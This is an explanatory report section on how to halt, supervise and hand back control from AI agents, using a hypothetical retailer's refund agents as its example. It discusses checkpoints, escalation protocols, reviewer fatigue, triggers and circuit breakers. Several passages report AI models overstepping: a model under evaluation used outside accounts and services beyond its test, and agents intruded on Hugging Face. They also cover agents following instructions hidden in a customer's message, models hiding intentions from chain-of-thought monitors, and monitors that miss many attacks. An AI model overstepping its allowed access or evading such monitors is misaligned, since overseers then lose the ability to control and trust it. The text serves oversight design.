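Rules sometimes increase the number of completed tasks. In the airline tests, a forbidden cancellation already counts as a failure, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right. The gain Yu and colleagues measured in these tests is statistically uncertain for a single attempt but clearer when the agent must succeed two to four times in a row. Their airline agent also made only 116 changes with the rules, compared with 353 without them, because the checkpoint refused so many.

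Their low violation rates also depend on what the rules cover. More than half of the remaining violations in the retail test involved two policy clauses that no rule covered. One of them governs which card may receive a refund.

On some other AgentDojo tasks, the rules reduced the share of legitimate work completed by up to 76 percentage points. The reduction was largest where the agent had to act on information it had read, such as an account number in a bill. A rule that accepts only what the user has typed can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one planted by an attacker. The retailer would have the same problem if customers sent their bank details as attachments.

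Individual rules can be much less accurate than the average. One of Reddy and colleagues' rules, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled, fired 161 times and was right every time. Another, on baggage allowances, fired 42 times and was right twice.

The added delay is small when ordinary code makes the decision. AgentSpec's checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in agent runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds on a small set of tests, and NOMOS takes microseconds. Having a model judge each call is much slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that works this way, their simulations took 74% longer.

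All these tests used standing rules that the researchers had prepared in advance, and the main tests ran one agent at a time. They show that a checkpoint can enforce a good rule with little overhead, but they didn't test how well staff write one during an incident.

### Writing a rule in a hurry

Staff under pressure may ask a model to write the rule. In AgentSpec's tests, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky programs. Some misses came from rules that were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files mentioned in its examples.

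Yu and colleagues found more serious mistakes. Of the 79 candidate rules their model extracted from the airline policy, 29 had structural defects. The retail policy included an instruction to authenticate customers first, which the model turned into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate them. An emergency rule can fail in the same way. If the retailer blocks all changes to refund records, staff can't use their tools to mark a wrong refund as recovered.

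NOMOS runs fixed checks on new rules to find such mistakes, then replays recorded calls against the rules to find which ones they would have refused. In one trial, the replay caught a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The retailer could do the same, and a checkpoint as fast as NOMOS could replay an hour of calls from all 200 agents in seconds.

While money is leaving the company, though, it is usually better to block too much than to take ten minutes to discuss the right threshold. The retailer could immediately halt all refunds, test a narrower rule on the last hour's calls, and switch to that rule if the results look right.

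### When the checkpoint itself fails

A checkpoint can crash, lose its connection to the order database or hit a bug in one of its rules. It then either blocks every call it cannot check (failing closed) or lets those calls through (failing open).

Reddy and colleagues made their software fail open. If a rule causes an error, the software records the error and allows the call, so that bugs in the rules don't block legitimate work. That is sensible in a benchmark, and perhaps for order lookups. But if a decision class has been halted, failing open would end the halt as soon as the checkpoint crashed, and the wrong refunds would resume.

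If all refunds depend on one checkpoint that fails closed, a crash stops correct refunds as well, and staff have to process them by hand. The retailer can set the behaviour separately for each class, so that payments fail closed and lookups fail open.

A rule can also fail open while the checkpoint is working normally. Suppose an agent requests a refund of "the full order" without giving an amount. The check "amount > $100" has nothing to compare, so it may come out false, and the refund goes through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to write requirements that a call must meet instead of prohibitions it must avoid, because a missing fact then blocks the call:

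```
  allow a refund only if an amount is present
                     and amount <= $100
  otherwise hold it in the staff queue
```

Their tests on a workplace chat system show how this choice can affect both security and ordinary work. One rule checked a field that the relevant calls did not contain, so it never blocked anything. After they replaced it with a broader rule, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

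Large companies usually run several copies of a checkpoint, and a new rule has to reach all of them. If the new rule blocks large refunds and one copy out of eight still has the old rules, about an eighth of those refunds will go through. A copy that cannot confirm it has the latest rules should therefore hold any call that involves money.

### Kill functionality in securities trading

Securities firms have used similar controls for years, because their trading algorithms can send thousands of wrong orders before anyone notices. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls for checks before an order reaches a trading venue, real-time alerts during trading and further controls afterwards. The pre-order checks correspond to the tool-call checkpoint.

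The regulation's chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds "kill functionality". As an emergency measure, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm could cancel all its orders but not just those of one faulty algorithm.

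According to *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a firm may use a combination of procedures and switches across different systems instead of a single button. A single decision by the firm must still be able to immediately withdraw all its trading orders or any subset of them. For the retailer, one instruction from the person in charge would halt large refunds everywhere, even if three systems had to carry it out.

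Kill functionality cancels only orders that have not yet led to a trade, so a firm that has already bought the wrong shares still owns them. Cancelling orders also doesn't stop an algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm needs to block those as well.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces in the FCA Handbook, requires trading venues to have their own kill function. They must cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The retailer could ask its payment service for a similar arrangement in case its own systems stop responding during an incident.

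### Knight Capital, August 2012

The failure of Knight Capital's order router on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen without such controls. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router failed.

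In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, orders meant for the new code started the old function on the eighth server. The function had originally stopped once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest, so it kept sending orders.

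SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight did have controls, but most of them came before the router. None compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it, although another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete. At that point a very simple rule would have been enough:

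```
  block an order if the customer's original order
  is already complete
```

The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders now activated it there too, and the fault spread from one server to the others.

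Disconnecting SMARS would have been safer than repairing it, and the rest of the firm could have kept trading. The router normally handled only about a tenth of Knight's volume, based on the SEC's figures. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

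## Handing decisions back to people

When the retailer's checkpoint halts refunds above $100, it puts them in a queue for staff to decide. Transferring a decision from an agent to a person like this is a handover. The work can continue, but only as fast as staff can get through the queue.

A handover can cover a single action, a whole task or everything the agents do. If agent 87 requests the $240 refund for the broken lamp and an employee approves it, the agent has handed over one action and keeps the case. If the employee takes over the case and writes to the customer herself, the agent has handed over the task. In a full handover, employees make all the decisions the 200 agents were making.

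### What has to come with the decision

The more an employee takes over, the more she needs to know about what the agent was doing.

| | One action | One task | All authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The order and the customer's complaint | The whole conversation, including anything the agent promised | A list of every open case |
| Pending actions | The refund, with its amount and the card that will receive it | Tool calls that the agent sent but no service has confirmed | All queued calls, scheduled tasks and running sub-agents |
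| Reasons | The rule that held the refund | Why the agent stopped working on the case | What went wrong, and which agents' records staff can trust |
| Deadline | When the customer expects an answer | The next thing due in the case | The most urgent deadlines across all cases |
| If nobody answers | The refund stays unpaid | The case goes to another employee | The agents stay stopped |

Pending actions are easy to overlook, and an employee who doesn't know about an unconfirmed refund may pay it again. The control plane also has to stop the agent from acting on the case, or the agent and the employee may both pay the customer.

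An approval can go out of date too. Suppose the lamp refund enters the queue at two o'clock, a colleague sends the customer a new lamp at three, and the employee approves the refund at four. The checkpoint should look up the order again before it forwards an approved call.

The retailer should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers the agent. Leaving a refund unpaid is usually safe, because the delay annoys the customer but the retailer may never recover money refunded by mistake. In other cases, waiting does more harm. For example, if an agent asks whether to stop a misaddressed parcel and nobody replies before it ships, the parcel will go to the wrong address.

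Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, handles this problem with fixed limits. In its "auto mode", a classifier (here, a second model that checks actions) blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program stops the model and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. Ending the process is reasonable for code that a programmer can run again later. The retailer would do better to suspend its agent, since a customer may be halfway through a refund.

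### Confirmations, watch mode and return of control

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, and later that year folded it into ChatGPT. Operator asked the user to confirm significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. It also let the user take over part of a task by using the browser directly to type a password or payment details.

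On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator switched to watch mode. The user had to supervise the agent, which paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode therefore handles unresponsive users well, but it doesn't hand over any decision unless the user steps in. It also needs one attentive person per agent, so the retailer would need 200 people.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, has a feature called return of control. The agent chooses a function and its input values, and Bedrock sends the request to the customer's application instead of running the function itself. The application can carry out the request, reject it or refer it to an employee, and then sends the result back so that the agent can continue.

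Bedrock's return of control feature passes the decision to software rather than directly to a person. A person sees the request only if the company has built a screen for it and assigned someone to watch that screen. A separate setting prompts the user to confirm an action. Neither feature sends the request to a second person if the first is unavailable.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol that covers what happens when people don't answer. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one is not a standard. The version of 5 September 2026 is labeled a work in progress and expires in March 2027.

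The protocol relies on a controller in the control plane. When a trigger occurs, such as an exhausted budget or a policy that requires human judgement, the controller puts the agent's session into a pending state. It then refuses every change the agent requests, even one that policy would otherwise allow. The agent can still read records and make plans.

This makes the pending state a strong pause, but one that can be abused. Anyone who can trigger escalations can freeze the agent's work until people answer, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent can trigger them.

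The controller next sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list, the designation chain. The request includes the agent's goal, its proposed action, its stated confidence, the trigger, and the actions available to the agent if the person approves. If the person has to choose between options, the request must list two to five, each with a plain statement of its consequences and whether staff can undo it. The wording must be neutral. For example, "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" is not.

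Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds. If the message cannot be delivered, the controller goes straight to the next person. If the time runs out, the controller normally moves on too, and must notify the next person within 30 seconds. When the last person's time runs out, the controller suspends the work by default, or terminates the session if the operator chose that beforehand.

Suppose the retailer lists three people and gives each five minutes. If none of them responds, the lamp refund is suspended after 15 minutes, plus up to a minute for the two transfers. Each person may also ask once for an extension no longer than the original limit. If all three use the full extension and still don't decide, the customer waits about half an hour.

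An operator can also configure the controller to approve some actions when a person doesn't decide in time. Sato forbids this for actions that the operator has designated as high-value and for those that a policy has sent to a person. Any other action must pass another policy check before the controller approves it.

People can answer with six types of decision:

| Decision | Effect | Example at the retailer |
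|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if policy allows it | Pay the $240 |
| Approve with constraints | The action goes ahead within added limits | Pay only to the original card, within ten minutes |
| Redirect | The agent may take a different action that the person names | Send a new lamp instead |
| Terminate | The session ends and the controller revokes its authority | End the agent's run because it has invented three complaints |
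| Defer | The person gets more time | Wait for the warehouse to check the parcel |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets more resources, such as computing budget | Let the agent finish a long investigation |

The last type applies only when an agent is running out of resources, so an employee can't use it to approve a refund. Approval never overrides policy. If an employee approves a refund to a card and the retailer's rules forbid it, the controller still blocks the refund.

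The six do not include a plain refusal. Sato allows one only when the controller asks for clarification or confirmation before an action, and notes that refusal's place in the protocol still needs confirming. Otherwise, an employee who just wants to say no has to redirect the agent or terminate the session.

Terminating is harder than approving because the controller rejects a termination without a written reason that includes its safety basis, while approvals need no explanation except in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. A written reason helps investigators, but requiring it before the agent stops conflicts with the machine builders' principle that one human action should be enough for an emergency stop. The retailer could let an employee suspend the agent immediately and write the explanation afterwards.

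### Three hundred reviewers

A designation chain helps when one person is away. It does little when everyone is busy. Suppose each of the retailer's 200 agents makes 30 sensitive decisions an hour, and an employee needs three minutes to review one:

```
200 agents x 30 decisions      = 6,000 decisions an hour
60 minutes / 3 minutes         = 20 reviews per person an hour
6,000 / 20                     = 300 reviewers
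```

This assumes that reviewers never take a break and that requests arrive evenly. If each person reviews for 50 minutes of every hour, the retailer needs 360 reviewers.

Twenty reviewers can handle 400 decisions an hour, but the agents send 6,000 requests an hour. After the first hour, 5,600 requests are waiting, enough work for another 14 hours. To keep up, each reviewer would have to make a decision every 12 seconds.

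A full handover is therefore close to a shutdown for most customers, unless the retailer ranks the decisions or drops some. It might handle refunds for missing medical supplies first, tell other customers to expect a delay, and stop offering goodwill credits. The people receiving the cases also need working accounts and enough practice to do the job without an agent.

For some decisions, a hurried twelve-second review may be worse than none, because the decision is then marked as approved when nobody has thought about it. Turan (2026) simulated this problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by programming agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A model scored each action's risk, and a simulated reviewer judged those above a threshold. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review,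 to a minimum of 20%.

When the reviewer had a capacity of 50 reviews, sending them every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 72% of actions reduced that to 22%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

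These percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers because, as Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. The simulation does show the value of measuring how reviewers' reliability changes with workload before adding more approvals.

It also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. With a capacity of 25, Turan placed one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. A cautious policy sent 44 of the harmless actions (88%) for review, and the reviewer then approved the malicious one about 40% of the time. A policy that sent only 26% left the reviewer fresh enough to catch it.

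### How well people take over

Even with a short queue, a person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. Research on automated driving gives some idea of how much. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to intervene. Drivers with a phone or other device in their hands took longer.

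Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. A time limit set at the average would be too short for the slowest people, who may need several times as long.

These times measure how long a driver takes to start acting, and good decisions may take longer. A driver can already see the road, but an employee who takes over a refund case has to read the conversation, check the order and work out what the agent has already done, so three minutes may be optimistic.

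Another difficulty is that people may not intervene even when the rules require it. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around) if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is much too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around.

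The pilots who continued unstable approaches were already at the controls and had a clear rule, so slow takeover can't explain their decision. Most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so continuing rarely causes visible harm, while a go-around means delay and extra work. Similarly, a reviewer who stops an agent delays customers immediately and may never learn whether the stop prevented any harm.

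People may also trust a machine's judgement over their own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed research on this tendency and pooled medical studies that compared decisions made with and without computer advice. In those studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

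An approval screen encourages the same mistake. The employee sees a finished refund request, often with a plausible reason from the agent, and has to find what is wrong with it. She might judge better if she read the customer's complaint and decided on a refund amount before seeing the agent's.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot oversee them as the policies require. He also argued that such policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because a person is nominally in charge.

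Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. He wrote mainly about software that advises officials, which differs from an agent that acts by itself. But his test applies just as well to a company that tries to meet a legal duty of human oversight by adding an "approve" button.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Programmers have supervised more agents than most people, and their habits change with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%.

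Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but people also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The data also cover only one company's product, used mostly for programming, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

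Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real programming sessions, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked for clarification (3.5–5.2% of turns versus 3.0–3.2%, depending on how users were working). The two samples may contain different users and tasks, which could explain the difference.

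Corrections after a turn had finished were far more common in *SWE-chat*, following about 46% of prompts. Correcting afterwards works for code because programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the most direct test of it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

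Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not hurt their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, it isn't encouraging that so few refused a clearly dangerous command, even early in a session.

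Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command at a time. Most permission requests are probably harmless, though, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Better agents could explain part of this pattern, but the study's analysis of reviewers' comments points towards habit.

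Poor approval requests make careful review difficult even for an alert person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request contained too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

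A company should therefore be cautious about treating repeated approval as permission to stop asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If the retailer's system learned from such clicks to stop asking about refunds to new cards, it would be basing that rule on staff fatigue.

Sato's protocol tries to detect fatigue by giving each reviewer a readiness score between 0 and 1. The default weights are 0.25 for response time, 0.20 each for variety of decisions, written reasons and session length, and 0.15 for signs of emotional strain. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the controller stops accepting that person's approvals for 30 minutes.

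Suppose a reviewer early in her shift has approved ten requests in a row, each in under three seconds and without writing down a reason. She scores zero on the first three measures and the maximum on the last two. Her overall score is 0.35, so the controller makes her rest. If she had refused one request just before her last five approvals, her score would be 0.45 and she could continue.

The score can therefore miss a careless reviewer who occasionally refuses a request, and it may stop a careful one whose requests are simple. Compulsory rest also removes reviewers when the queue is longest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists measures a company can plan in advance, including rotating people between tasks and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval. At the retailer, an employee whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly shouldn't approve refunds.

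### Keeping review for the decisions that need it

The usual reply to these problems is that people should review only actions that could do serious harm or that the system cannot judge with confidence. Anthropic takes this view and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, even when auto mode is on.

Reviewing only the irreversible decisions would take far fewer people. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share of the retailer's 6,000 sensitive decisions an hour were irreversible, people would need to review 48 an hour, which would take three reviewers. Anthropic relied on its own model to classify the calls, and the retailer's share is probably higher because refunds are harder to reverse than edits to code. But even at 5%, the retailer would need 15 reviewers instead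 of 300.

It is difficult to choose which decisions to hand back to people. Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. On these hard cases, using the risk scores to catch every dangerous action meant sending almost every safe one for review as well.

Anthropic's classifier makes mistakes too. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Simon Willison, who writes about software, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test.

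An agent's uncertainty is a useful reason to ask a person, but it can't be the only one, because an agent may be confidently wrong. Sato's controller therefore has to escalate some situations, such as signs of serious harm or an exhausted budget, even if the agent has expressed no doubt. The retailer could hold every refund to a new bank account, however confident the agent is.

With 20 reviewers, the retailer might reserve 300 of its 400 hourly reviews for the most harmful decisions, 60 for uncertain ones and 40 for a random sample of the rest. Staff can use the random sample to find errors that the ranking misses. The sample covers 320 decisions over an eight-hour day, so if 1% of the decisions it is drawn from are wrong, staff should find about three errors.

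The retailer can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did in its study, by occasionally adding a fake refund request that they should refuse. If they approve most of the fakes, sending them more requests won't make customers' money safer. The retailer would do better to show them fewer requests, with more information about each, or to block that kind of refund until it has fixed the fault.

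## Deciding when to intervene

A trigger is the signal or threshold that starts an intervention, such as suspending an agent, halting large refunds or handing cases to staff. A faulty agent goes on doing harm if the trigger comes too late, while a trigger that is too sensitive keeps interrupting agents that are working correctly.

A simple formula gives the cost of a late trigger:

```
harm before the stop = rate of harmful actions
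                       x (detection time + decision time + execution time)
```

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alarm, and decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop. Execution time runs from the order until the harmful actions end, so it includes any delay while an old access token still works.

Suppose one of the retailer's agents issues two wrong refunds a minute, averaging $60 each. The table compares a manual stop with an automatic limit that pauses any agent after ten refunds in ten minutes.

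| | Accounts team and manager | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 20 minutes | None |
| Execution | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Wrong refunds by one agent | 180 ($10,800) | 11 ($660) |
| Wrong refunds if all 200 agents have the fault | 36,000 ($2.16 million) | 2,200 ($132,000) |

Detection takes up most of the human delay. The retailer would avoid 20 wrong refunds per agent if the manager decided twice as fast, and 90 if the accounts team noticed the fault after 15 minutes instead of an hour.

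The formula assumes a steady rate, which real faults don't always have. Knight Capital's fault spread from one server to the others while engineers were trying to fix it. Some harm also happens all at once. If an agent deletes the customer database, stopping it afterwards doesn't prevent the loss, so the checkpoint has to hold calls like that before they run.

### What can start a stop

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as $500 in refunds per agent per hour or 60 tool calls a minute. It works even if nobody knows why the agent is spending, so it can contain a fault that nobody foresaw. But it doesn't stop an agent that pays wrong refunds slowly enough to stay under the limit. With a limit of $500 each, 200 faulty agents could pay out almost $100,000 an hour, so the retailer also needs a limit on total refunds across all agents.

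An anomaly score measures how far an agent's behaviour is from normal. One common version subtracts the average from the observed value and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the value usually varies. If agents average four refunds an hour with a standard deviation of two, an agent that issues 14 in an hour scores (14 − 4) / 2 = 5. A score of 5 is very unusual, although 14 refunds may be well below the fixed limit.

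An unusual number doesn't necessarily mean there is a fault. If the retailer recalls a dangerous kettle, every agent's score will jump. A fault can also look normal if the agents were already paying wrong refunds when the retailer measured the average.

Anomaly detection helped to stop a real test in July 2026. A model that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating had used outside accounts and services that were not part of the test. According to OpenAI, which made the model, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. That hour includes the time taken to decide and act, but not the time before the activity was detected.

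A second model can review the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. For example, a payment log may show only a $240 refund, while the reasoning may reveal that the agent was following an instruction hidden in a customer's message. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but researchers worry that changes in training could undermine it.

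A model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its goals, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

Such monitors can also miss many attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that it missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. Rerunning the same monitor would therefore not have caught most of the attacks it missed.

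Outsiders may notice harm before the operator does. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. The retailer's payment service might spot a surge in refunds. Customers are less dependable, because someone who receives $240 by mistake has little reason to report it. A report also has to reach someone who can stop the agent, and that person has to consider whether the report is genuine.

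### Stopping when a signal is lost

If a monitor crashes, it raises no alarms, and staff may take the silence to mean that all is well. A dead man's switch avoids this by stopping the system when a regular signal is missing. On many trains, the driver has to hold down a handle or pedal, and letting go applies the brakes.

For the retailer's agents, the control plane could send the checkpoint a permission to continue every ten seconds. If 30 seconds pass without one, the checkpoint stops forwarding tool calls. The agents then stop whether the monitor has crashed, an attacker has disabled it, or someone has unplugged a cable by mistake.

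The signal may continue when it should stop. In 2003, a train driver had a fatal heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his body held the pedal down. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a buzzer at intervals. The retailer's system would have the same flaw if a script sent the permission every ten seconds whether or not the monitor was working. It would be safer to send the permission only if the monitor has recently flagged a planted test case.

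The drawback is that every long monitor outage stops all 200 agents, so the retailer could apply the switch only to calls that move money, the same limit it can use when a checkpoint fails.

### The software circuit breaker

Programmers use an automatic trigger called a circuit breaker to stop a program from calling a service that keeps failing. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, so calls can pass when the breaker is "closed" but not when it is "open".

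| State | Effect on calls | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls pass, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker rejects calls immediately | After a waiting period, it becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few trial calls pass | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

The example code in *Circuit Breaker*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, opens the breaker after five failures and allows a trial call after a tenth of a second. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a version that counts only failures within a set interval, so that occasional errors don't add up over weeks, and closes again only after several trial calls in a row succeed.

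The circuit breaker pattern needs some changes before it can stop a faulty agent. When a retailer's agent requests a wrong refund, the payment service pays it and reports success, so an ordinary breaker would never open. The retailer has to define failure itself, for example as a refund with no complaint on file.

The breaker should also stay open until staff have looked for the cause, instead of resetting automatically after a waiting period. An overloaded server may recover within seconds if other programs stop sending it requests, but waiting won't fix a faulty refund rule.

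Even then, a few successful trials are weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone. Suppose one refund in ten is wrong and the breaker closes after three correct ones. It will close 73% of the time with the fault still present (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If it requires 30 correct refunds, that falls to about 4%.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Take a company whose agents run a million sessions a day, ten of which need stopping. Its monitor catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

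```
real alarms     95% of 10           = 9.5
false alarms    0.1% of 999,990     = about 1,000
share real      9.5 / 1,009.5       = 0.94%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Improving the catch rate to 100% would barely change this, because it would add only one real alarm every two days. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to reduce wrong flags to about one in 105,000 harmless sessions. Checking the existing alarms at three minutes each takes about 50 hours of staff time a day.

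OpenAI's experience suggests that the most serious cases can be very rare in everyday use. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the company's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions of its internal programming agents over five months. None triggered the highest alert level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert for people to review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. Both counts exclude anything the monitor missed.

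An alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real can still justify a response if responding to a false alarm would cause a small enough loss. Intervening is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the loss from a needless intervention, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false. The next table applies this rule to three responses, using invented figures for the losses.

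| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm it must prevent if 0.94% of alarms are real | Harm it must prevent if 46% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the refund by ten minutes | $0.10 | $11 | $0.12 |
| Suspend the agent and save its state | $5 | $526 | $5.85 |
| Terminate the agent | $50 | $5,263 | $58 |

The retailer can justify delaying a $240 refund for ten minutes on weak evidence, but not terminating the agent. The delay is easy to reverse if the alarm is false, but it prevents harm only if something better than the first monitor checks the refund during that time.

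Such a check could raise the share of alarms that are real to the 46% in the last column. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about nine real alarms and ten false ones remain each day, which makes a stronger response reasonable. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If a kettle recall confuses both, the second check will filter out few of the resulting false alarms.

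When the possible harm is very severe, even a small chance of it may justify intervening. For example, if an alarm suggests that an agent is copying customers' bank details to an unknown server, a 1% chance that the alarm is correct may justify cutting the agent's network access immediately.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A pause can prevent harm altogether if the alarm comes before the harm does. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tried to predict violations that build up from permitted steps, such as when an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and then emails the file to an outside address.

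Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers then measured how often agents moved from each level to another in one step. They modeled these movements as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one.

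An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 74% chance of staying at mild. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. These figures give the chance of a violation within two steps:

```
violation at the first step               0.130
stays mild, then violation   0.74 x 0.13 = 0.096
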